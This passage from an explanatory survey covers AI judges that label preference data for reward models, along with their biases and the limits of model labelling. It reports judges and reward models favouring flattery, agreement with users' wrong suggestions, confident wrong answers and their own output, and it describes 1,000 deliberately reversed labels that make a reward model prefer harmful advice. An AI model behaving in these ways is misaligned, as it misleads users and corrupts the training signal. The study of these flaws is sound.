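The experiment is good evidence for using confidence weights with model labels, but weaker evidence that doing so works better than human labelling. The score is how often a reward model, from the Skywork series in the case of HH-RLHF, preferred the trained policy's response to one from its starting model. Each starting model had been trained to imitate the responses that its own set of labels favoured. If the small model's labels produced a weaker starting model, that model would have been easier to beat. Each result also comes from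 a single run.

### When confidence misleads

Confidence is useful when a model is unsure about the pairs it gets wrong, but it fails when the model has a consistent bias. If a judge always picks the longer answer, a preference model trained on its labels will learn to do the same. It will then be most confident about pairs with a large difference in length, including those where the shorter answer is better. Routing low-confidence pairs to people will miss these pairs, and weighting labels by confidence will give them extra influence.

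Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the confident labels that makes up less than 0.1 percent of the data, or fewer than 50 pairs in a set of 50,000. If people found no mistakes in 50 randomly chosen pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent. People checking a sample that size will notice if the judge gets the task badly wrong, but they could miss a modest bias.

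Dorner and colleagues also warn that letting a judge skip comparisons when its confidence is low creates a new bias if the skipped cases are related to the performance of the model being evaluated. Suppose a new model wins 55 percent of easy comparisons and 75 percent of hard ones, and 40 percent of comparisons are hard. It wins 63 percent overall, but its measured win rate would be 55 percent if the judge skipped the hard ones.

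A model may also mislabel the preferences of particular groups, because it may have learned a different standard. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse backgrounds. In the activations of a pretrained Llama model, the responses people chose were, on average, clearly separated from those they rejected. After Meta's instruction and preference training, this separation largely disappeared. This suggests that training a model on mainstream preferences can make it a worse judge of other people's preferences.

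As a remedy, the researchers train a probe on the model's activations, using at most 500 human-labelled pairs, and then use it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF the probe was right 57 to 62 percent of the time, while five models that judged the pairs directly scored between 47 and 51 percent. Those five scores are unusually low. The judges tested by Cao and colleagues averaged 60 percent on the same dataset, so the setup may explain some of the gap. With the same number of human labels, policies trained on the probe's labels did better than policies trained directly on the human ones. However, the researchers trained policies only on standard datasets, so they have not shown that the method works for the groups it is meant to help.

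### What each method needs from people

The methods differ in which pairs people label as well as in how many.

| Use of human labels | Human labels in the experiments or examples | Pairs people label |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an estimated win rate | 300 in place of 400, at 75% agreement | A random sample |
| Correcting a training loss (Xia and colleagues) | 5 to 30% of 14,764, supplied by models | A sample covering the same kinds of prompts and responses |
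| Routing (Xu and colleagues) | 6 to 7% of the dataset | The most doubtful pairs |
| Guiding a clean-up (Liu and colleagues) | Part of about 1 million, for a set of 40 million | Varied pairs, checked with tools |
| Training a small labeller (Afzali and colleagues) | 20 to 30%, or at least 34,000 for HH-RLHF | A random sample |
| Training a probe (Galatolo and Beloucif) | Up to 500 | Pairs from the target group |

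With only a few hundred human labels, a developer can correct a win rate, train a probe or fit weights to a judge's feature scores. Go and colleagues found that these weights became stable after about 500 pairs. Routing becomes practical with several thousand labels. Training a separate labeller took tens of thousands in these experiments, so it mainly suits developers who already have a large human dataset and want to extend it.

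Whatever the method, it makes sense to set aside a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons for human labelling before allocating the rest of the human labels. These can show whether the judge's confident labels contain systematic errors, which human labels on only the low-confidence pairs would miss. The finished policy needs its own human comparisons, because the judge's bias may be different on new responses.

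## How errors in model labels reach the trained model

Random mistakes in labels largely cancel out, but the preference model learns a bias that many labels share. If the judge favours long answers, for example, the preference model learns to treat length as part of what makes a response good, and a policy trained on its scores exaggerates that bias.

### A noisy annotator and a biased judge

Suppose every pair contains a right answer and a wrong one, one of them long and the other short. An annotator picks the right answer 70 percent of the time, whatever its length. A judge picks the right answer 90 percent of the time when it is long and 60 percent when it is short. If the right answer is long in half of the pairs, the judge is correct 75 percent of the time, more often than the annotator.

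A Bradley–Terry model with two weights, one for correctness and one for length, shows the difference. With the annotator's labels, the correctness weight is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the length weight is zero apart from sampling error, which is typically about 0.22 with 100 labels and 0.02 with 10,000. With the judge's labels, the two weights must add up to log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and differ by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so the correctness weight is 1.30 and the length weight is 0.90. Collecting more labels from the judge makes the estimate of the length weight more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

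Given two equally good answers, a preference model with these weights predicts that the long one will win 71 percent of the time. Optimization amplifies this preference. Under the penalized objective introduced earlier, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$. With $\tau = 0.3$, the odds of a long answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.90/0.3}$, or about 20. A policy that originally wrote long answers half the time would then write them 95 percent of the time. With the annotator's 10,000 labels, a typical random error would raise the share of long answers from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. With 100 labels, it could raise the share to about two-thirds, so random errors still matter when labels are scarce.

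The example fits the rule of thumb, cited by Lambert, that human labels are noisier but less biased than model labels. Measurements of length bias support the rule on average but not for every judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their preference for longer responses with people's. GPT-4o mini favoured long responses by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. The average judge favoured them by 4.7 points more. People favour long responses too, so a judge that matched them would still be biased towards length.

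### Length and formatting

Judges also seem to assess wordiness differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. People apparently distinguish a long answer from one that uses more words than it needs. Length is one of several surface features that can raise a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also lists a large number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

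Developers have tried to remove length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on school mathematics. The researchers generated right and wrong solutions of similar length, averaging about 171 and 184 words, and then had a language model pad the right ones to about 477 words. A preference model without length bias should choose the right solution equally often whether or not it is padded. The oldest model did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the right one once it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers.

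A developer has to measure the direction of bias in each judge or preference model. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of four judges, and notes that overall agreement with people can hide differences in bias between judges.

### Approval without better content

Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the right answer contained this hedge and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it is wrong.

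Agreeing with the user can have a similar effect. The researchers took questions that preference models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The oldest model did worst, but one of the newer ones still reached 58 percent.

Model judges can also favour answers with extra detail, even when the detail doesn't affect whether the answer is right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about images. In the original test data, the more informative answer was the wrong one in only 32 percent of pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65 percent. When the researchers raised that share to 50 percent, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Always choosing the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would have scored 68 percent on the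 first set and 50 percent on the second, so the original score was little evidence that the judges had checked the answers against the images.

### A model's own writing

A judge may also favour responses it wrote. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own medical answers with the rank other judges gave them. Every judge placed its own answers higher, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The size of the effect did not correspond to the quality of the answers.

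Raw score comparisons can mislead. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores ten recent judges gave their own responses with the scores they gave other models' responses. The raw differences ranged from 1.09 points in favour of the judge's own responses, for Kimi K2.6, to 0.90 points against them, for a small Qwen model. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

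*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) explains one way self-preference bias can look larger than it is. A judge that gets a question wrong is likely to have trouble judging any answer to that question, including its own. The paper therefore measures self-preference as the difference between how often a judge approves its own wrong answer and how often it approves an equally wrong answer from a similar model.

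For preference training, the reason for the bias matters less than its direction. A model may favour its own responses because it writes in the style it rates highest, but its labels will still reward that style whether or not people like it. Preference models can learn such biases too. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of a particular language model, compared with other models. For some models, this correlated with the reward at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, though the average was only about 0.1.

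### Preference leakage

A judge's liking for its own style can extend to other models that have learned that style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when one language model generates training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge related to the first model evaluates the student. The judge may give the student a higher score because of habits that the student copied from the data. Li and colleagues consider three kinds of relatedness between the data generator and the judge:

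- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other model or trained it on the other model's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as different versions or sizes of GPT, and so tend to share a design and much of their training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers. They used pretrained versions so that earlier instruction training would not add another model's tendencies. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged comparisons between the trained models on two public prompt sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

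Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i)-W(i,j)}{W(i,i)+W(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j)-W(j,i)}{W(j,j)+W(j,i)}\right]$$

Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 62 percent of the time when GPT-4o judges and 38 percent when Gemini judges. The first fraction is then 24/100, or 0.24. If the same two figures apply to Gemini's student with the judges reversed, the score is 24 percent. A score of this size can therefore mean that each student clearly wins under its own judge. The table gives the average over both sets of prompts.

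| Models that generated the data and judged | Mistral students (%) | Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The last row shows that leakage does not always appear, even when each judge evaluates its own student. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student and is zero whenever they agree. If both favored the style of GPT-4o's student and each gave it 70 percent of the wins, the score would be zero despite the shared bias. When the score is high, determining which judge is biased would require human choices between the same responses.

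A judge model from a different company is therefore not necessarily an independent check. A developer who trained on GPT-4o's answers and then checked GPT-4o's verdict with Llama might mistake the two models' similar preferences for confirmation.

### How leakage depends on the relationship and the training

Li and colleagues ran further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows how the score changed with the relationship between the data generator and the judge.

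| Relationship | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a new student. This extra step barely weakened the judge's style. The low figure in the last row needs more caution because the judges there, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker than the others, and a judge that chooses more randomly will show less of any preference.

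The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6 percent when the student imitated a model's answers, but only 5.2 percent when the student first trained on human-written data and then learned through DPO from that model's choices between responses. Model labels seem to pass on much less of a judge's style than model-written text does. This supports the earlier suspicion that imitation did well in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues partly because it matched the evaluator's style.

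Leakage rose steadily with the share of model-written data in the training set, with no safe threshold. It was strongest in the smallest student models. It was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, as one would expect if the judges were responding to style.

The judges favoured their own students even though they did about as well as guessing when asked which responses were their students'. A small trained classifier, however, matched responses to the three students with 82.4 percent accuracy. In another test, a language model rewrote the responses to neutralize their style while keeping the meaning. This lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Neutralizing the formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent.

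### When people do not notice a swapped choice

Human errors are not purely random either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice their choice being reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a new page that showed the response they had selected. On four pairs per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead.

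In 91 percent of the 200 cases, people did not report that the response they chose had been swapped for the one they rejected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus, then defended the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

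The result does not mean that 91 percent of human labels are wrong, because an annotation platform records the original click, which nobody swaps. The new page showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory. In about a third of cases, the reason they gave still fitted the response they had originally chosen, and it clearly fitted the swapped one in only 21 percent. The experiment suggests that many choices between chatbot responses reflect weak preferences, which the wording or layout of the task could influence. If every annotator sees the same layout, the resulting errors will not cancel out.

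Wu then calmly told 15 language model judges that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement at most 1.5 percent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. The models had an easier task than people because their original choice and reasoning remained in the conversation. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, but only four of the 15 judges became significantly worse, and six still caught nearly every false statement.

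Pressure had a stronger effect. When the user said that the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median judge changed its choice 91.4 percent of the time. A judge that labels each pair in a single step would not face this pressure directly, but the result is still a reason to keep the opinions of users and developers out of the judge's input.

### Reversed labels and the reward signal

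Wu's third experiment measured how much damage wrong labels do. He randomly reversed between 10 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained preference models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on them. When 16.3 percent of the labels were wrong, the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half. The larger model's gap fell by half when 32.6 percent were wrong. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs changed little, as the table shows.

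| Labels reversed (%) | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 17.4 |

Some narrowing of the score gap is appropriate when labels are noisier. If people choose one response over another 90 percent of the time, randomly reversing 16.3 percent of the labels lowers that share to 77 percent. The best-fitting score gap then falls from 2.20 to 1.21, but the order of the two responses stays the same. A developer could compensate for the smaller gap with a weaker penalty $\tau$.

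The scores also became less reliable in ways that a weaker penalty would not fix. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model changed its preference on 11.3 percent of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because most of these changes offset each other, with about 6.1 percent of pairs going from right to wrong and about 5.2 percent from wrong to right. Some of the changes might also have occurred if the model had been retrained on clean labels.

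The correlation between length and score also rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them reversed. With half reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random errors can therefore strengthen a systematic bias if they weaken the evidence about quality while a simple pattern remains easy to learn.

Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning, because people are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. But the test is harsher than ordinary indecision, because it reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator who guesses gets about half of them right.

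### Why accuracy is a weak test

The usual measure of a preference model's quality is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs it orders correctly. In the example of the biased judge, the fitted model gives a short right answer 1.30 points and a long wrong one 0.90. It orders every such pair correctly and would score 100 percent, but would still train a policy to write long answers. If length were measured on a continuous scale, a wrong answer with twice the extra length could gain 1.80 points and beat the short right answer.

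Wrong labels can make a preference model favour harmful responses while only slightly reducing its overall accuracy. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained a leading Llama-based preference model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful response always labelled as better. In seven fields outside this training, the model went from never preferring harmful advice to preferring it in 86 percent of pairs after the medical training and 97 percent after the financial training. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 percent to 78.5 and 79.0 percent. Both altered models still scored higher than an unaltered Qwen-based preference model, at 77.9 percent, so a developer choosing between either of them and the Qwen model by overall accuracy would have picked the one that favours harmful advice.

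Wu had to reverse about 16,000 labels at random to lower accuracy by 0.9 points, whereas Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 consistent labels to overturn a preference across many subjects. The experiments are not directly comparable, because every label in their additional training was wrong. Puri and Prakash also reversed the labels deliberately, and an ordinary judge's bias would be subtler. But accidental errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback marked the wrong response as preferred in nearly half of the dataset's examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

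A larger test set of the same kind would not solve the problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score calculated only from a fixed test set can show that a correction for bias has worked. They construct four cases with the same preference model, correction and test data, but different starting policies. After optimization, the correction succeeds in the first case. In the second it improves quality but strengthens a second bias, in the third it strengthens a second bias without improving quality, and in the fourth it simply lowers quality. The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the true quality of every test response is known.

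The proof works because the policy produces responses that the test set does not represent. This mismatch also explains why Raychev and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, found that more accurate judges sometimes trained worse policies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the preference model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. Developers should then check the quality of the new responses and whether they have become longer, more confident or more flattering.

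### Correcting for length

Fein and colleagues remove length bias inside the preference model. They compare its internal activations for padded and concise versions of right answers, and average the differences to find a direction $p$ associated with length. If $h$ is the activation from which the model calculates a score, they replace it with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$. In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 for all five models barely changed, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method also helped when the models chose the best of 64 responses. It raised length-adjusted win rates for four of the five models, and average accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

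The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging, but it could not fix the preference for agreeing with users, because weakening agreement with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with right ones.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, correct several biases at once during training. Part of their method adds a penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r, \phi_j)^2$$

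where each $\phi_j$ measures an unwanted feature. A program measures length, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. The resulting preference model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. It reached 87.8 percent on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size and 87.0 for the best earlier method. However, the correction for flattery is only as good as GPT-4o's ability to recognize it.

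Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a reward that subtracted a fixed amount for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the length penalty, training left both figures unchanged. Hedging takes extra words, and preference models already tend to score it lower, so a length penalty increases the incentive to drop it.

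The policy's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the decline. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution. Twelve of them showed better results after optimization but did not track the other biases.

### Unrelated judges and several judges

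Using different models for training and evaluation makes leakage less likely. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) goes further and lets no information pass between the judge that supervises training and the one that evaluates the result. This makes the evaluation more trustworthy but does not remove bias from the training labels. It also works only if the judges have different preferences, and the results for GPT-4o and Llama show that a developer cannot assume they do.

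Combining several judges reduces errors that they make independently. If three judges are each wrong on 25 percent of pairs and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong on about 16 percent. If they are all wrong on the same pairs, the vote is still wrong on 25 percent. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) trains judges towards the collective verdict of a group and reports that this weakens their preference for their own wrong answers. This training could still give each judge a bias that most of the group shares.

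Training on human-written text can also reduce self-preference bias. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured self-preference scores of 0.258 and 0.238 in two Llama judges. Fine-tuning on human data reduced the bias most, and text from several models reduced it slightly more than text from one.

Li and colleagues compared several remedies on pairs that people had already judged, where one response came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without any remedy, 18.3 with instructions to the judge, and 18.7 when the responses were paraphrased, even though removing style had helped in the earlier test. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. The most effective remedy, which estimated the bias on a separate set of examples and adjusted the judge's scores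 accordingly, reduced it to 7.3. As with the statistical corrections described earlier, the bias may be different in new responses.

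## What model judgements cannot supply

Correcting a judge's biases brings its labels closer to the choices people would make, but some gaps would remain even if the correction worked perfectly. A judge may lack information about what a particular person wants. It may give a single verdict on a question on which people disagree. And on some tasks it still can't distinguish good work from bad. Only the last gap is likely to close through model improvement alone, and each gap calls for a different human contribution.

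### Preferences the judge has no way of knowing

A model judge can use only its training data and its prompt. If a preference appears in neither, as with the poems about the sun, the model cannot recover it by reasoning, so the person has to state it or reveal it through choices.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated priorities with their choices, using the PRISM dataset. In PRISM, people first rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, then held a few conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people, seven qualities and 29,347 responses.

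Participants who had directly asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. A judge that had read those requests could have used them to help predict those ratings.

Past ratings were much less informative about an individual. On average, a participant's rating rose by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra length, but this effect varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the effects are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers. The median participant had six conversations, which is too few to identify who these people are. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights from the other half (0.02 on average across 12 features). In a simulation where participants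 differed by these amounts, the correlations were about as low.

Personal information hardly helped to predict people's choices. The most useful kind, written feedback from a person's other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points from 65.8 percent. A better general model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

On this evidence, a developer who trains one model for everybody loses little average accuracy by ignoring individual tastes. The loss could be much greater for someone with unusual tastes, or for a group that the judge's training data barely covers. But correcting for this takes little human input. A user can add a sentence to the prompt, and a few hundred choices from the group may be enough to train a probe or fit a set of weights.

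### How a 60/40 split becomes a unanimous label

Suppose a user who has just lost a job asks a chatbot for advice. One reply is warm and friendly, and the other is polite but distant. Suppose also that 60 percent of people prefer the warm reply and 40 percent prefer the distant one, and that a dataset contains 1,000 pairs like this.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm reply to a distant one, and 1,000 such pairs need labels. If one randomly chosen person labels each pair, about 600 labels will favour the warm reply and 400 the distant one. A language model that correctly predicts which reply is more popular will choose the warm one all 1,000 times, so its labels won't show that 40% of people prefer the distant one.

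The table shows what a preference model would learn from each set of labels, and how often a policy trained on the model's scores would write warm replies. Before this training, the policy writes them half the time. $\tau$ is again the strength of the penalty.

| Labels | Score gap | Warm replies at $\tau = 1$ (%) | Warm replies at $\tau = 0.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person per pair | 0.41 | 60 | 69 |
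| Judge, soft label of 0.95 | 2.94 | 95 | 99.7 |
| Judge, hard label of 1 | No limit | Approaches 100 | Approaches 100 |

With human labels and $\tau = 1$, the policy reproduces the split in the population. With a weaker penalty, it favours the majority's choice more strongly than the population does. Human labels preserve the information that a minority exists, but they do not guarantee that the trained policy will reflect the minority's preferences.

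The usual test of a judge, how often it agrees with human labels, would not reveal the problem. A judge that always picks the warm reply agrees with a random person 60 percent of the time, the highest rate any labeller could reach. Two random people agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The judge scores higher than a human annotator because it ignores the minority's preference.

Asking the judge five times doesn't help either, since it will probably give the same answer each time. Five people would disagree among themselves on 91 percent of these pairs. To find contested questions, developers therefore need several people to label the same pair, and must keep the separate answers rather than merge them into a majority vote. They can do this on a sample of pairs. Once they know people disagree about warmth, they can let users choose a style rather than train the model towards one.

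### What people say they want from AI

Real disagreements can look much like this example. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), another analysis of PRISM, examines how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers sorted what people mentioned into about 50 values.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent of respondents. Friendliness and support came next at 23 percent, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each and safety at 21 percent.

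These figures overstate how divided people are, because someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it. The same survey asked people to rate the importance of specific qualities from 0 to 100, and Chen and colleagues report averages of 89 for factual responses and 90 for helpful ones. Opinions varied more on safety, which averaged 81 with a standard deviation of 25, and on whether responses should reflect the user's values or culture, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

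Some people opposed qualities that others wanted. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent did not, and the rest had mixed views. Guardrails, such as refusing certain requests, came up in 11 percent of answers. Of those answers, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent were against. Some opponents called guardrails censorship.

People could also mean different things by the same word. Among those who asked for truthful answers, some wanted cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and others wanted unpopular views included. If one reply to a question about diet gave the official guidance and another also presented the dissenters' case, people who had all asked for truthfulness could choose differently between them. A judge told to prefer the more truthful reply would have to pick one meaning.

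Several respondents also wanted one behaviour by default and another on request, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. A written rule can easily state this condition, but a comparison between two responses records only which one was preferred.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that current methods fail to identify people's preferences, since models still invent facts. This is not convincing, since developers already know that users want accuracy, and models may invent facts because they lack the knowledge or fail to recognize when they lack it. The evidence about disagreement is stronger, though it comes from English-speaking crowdworkers and from short answers that two annotators coded with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49).

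### Language models as stand-in respondents

If a language model could predict how different people would answer, a developer could estimate these splits without asking anyone. So far, models have been better at interpreting the answers people give than at predicting them.

A model that sorted the PRISM answers agreed with the main human annotator (kappa of 0.55) slightly more closely than a second person did on the same sample. The main annotator had seen the model's results before coding the full set, which may have raised the agreement. The model also found more values in the answers than the annotator did. Still, the result suggests that models can help summarize what thousands of people have written.

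Predicting an individual's answers from a description of the person is harder. Chen and colleagues cite their earlier benchmark, in which language models given demographic profiles predicted individual survey responses no better than methods that used no language model. In PRISM, adding participants' demographic details and experience with AI to the general model lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also describe a follow-up that recontacted 530 PRISM participants after two years, in which training on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's.

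The results of Galatolo and Beloucif suggest that preference training may make matters worse. A model asked to answer as a retired farmer in Kenya may change its voice but still give the answer that its developers' annotators preferred.

Most of these tests concern individuals. Predicting the average for a large group should be easier, because individual differences cancel out, but an average hides disagreement within the group. A developer could ask a judge to estimate what share of people would choose each response, rather than which response is better. This would address the 60/40 problem directly if the estimates were accurate, but checking their accuracy requires answers from real people.

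### Stated priorities and the responses people reward

Methods that start from written principles assume that people can say what they want and that a judge can recognize it. Chen and colleagues found that both the wording of a preference and the way researchers measure it affect how well it matches people's ratings.

The researchers first measured each of the seven qualities with a simple property of the text. They counted numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality, and phrases expressing caution to measure safety. People who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably favour responses with more of the matching property. The average link was 0.08 on the paper's scale, too small to distinguish from zero.

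They then measured each quality by the reputation of the model that wrote the response. If other participants had rated a model's answers as factual, for example, all its responses got a high value for factuality. The average link rose to 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with a model's reputation for a different quality, so people were not just favouring models that were good at everything.

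The contrast suggests that people's stated priorities are real, but crude text measures don't capture what people mean by them. Counts of numbers and capitals in a response had almost no relation to whether participants found it factual. A language model judge should recognize factuality much better than these counts do, although the study did not test one.

The survey's list of qualities also left out features that strongly affected ratings. An extra standard deviation of length added 5.6 points to a rating, and lists and headings added 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers lowered the rating by 2.1. Participants also found longer responses more factual. The models dated from 2023 and half of their responses had 57 words or fewer, so this preference for length may not extend to the much longer answers that current models write.

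The results matter for methods such as Constitutional AI. Suppose a principle tells the judge to choose the more factual response, and the judge checks the claims and picks a short, accurate answer over a longer one that people would have rated higher. A comparison with human ratings would count this as an error. The judge did miss something if the longer answer contained more useful facts, but if that answer only looked more factual, the judge followed the principle better than the raters did.

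Agreement with quick human ratings is therefore a poor test of a judge that applies principles. A better test compares its choices with those of people who have the time and tools to check the facts, as annotators did in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project. For matters of taste, such as length or tone, there may be no facts to check, and the quick ratings are the better evidence.

Developers should also make principles concrete where they can. The researchers could learn something about how a person would rate length from a request for shorter answers, but not from that person's relative priorities among the seven qualities. If a constitution requires factual, helpful and safe responses but doesn't mention length, the judge will apply its own length preference, and most judges favour long answers more than people do.

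### Choosing between research proposals

A model may have accurate information about what people want and still lack the skill to recognize it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, tests whether language models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

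The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models scored close to 50 percent, the lowest scored about 41 percent, and all except Fable 5 were within two standard deviations of chance. Skill at other tasks evidently does not carry over automatically to this one. A preference model trained on labels from most of these models would learn almost nothing about which proposals researchers value.

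Even the 60 percent score is uncertain, because it comes from only 92 pairs. If all 19 models in the original test had been guessing, the best would have reached that score nearly half the time. Fable 5 probably has some skill, though, because its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored one proposal at a time.

Some of its errors also have a specific cause. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, *TASTE* reports 69 percent accuracy for Fable 5. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall score, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. A better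 prompt might therefore close a good part of the gap.

The human figure depends on filtering. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched only 53 percent of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident after discussion, and the required score gap raised it further. On the forum LessWrong, one of *TASTE*'s creators accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

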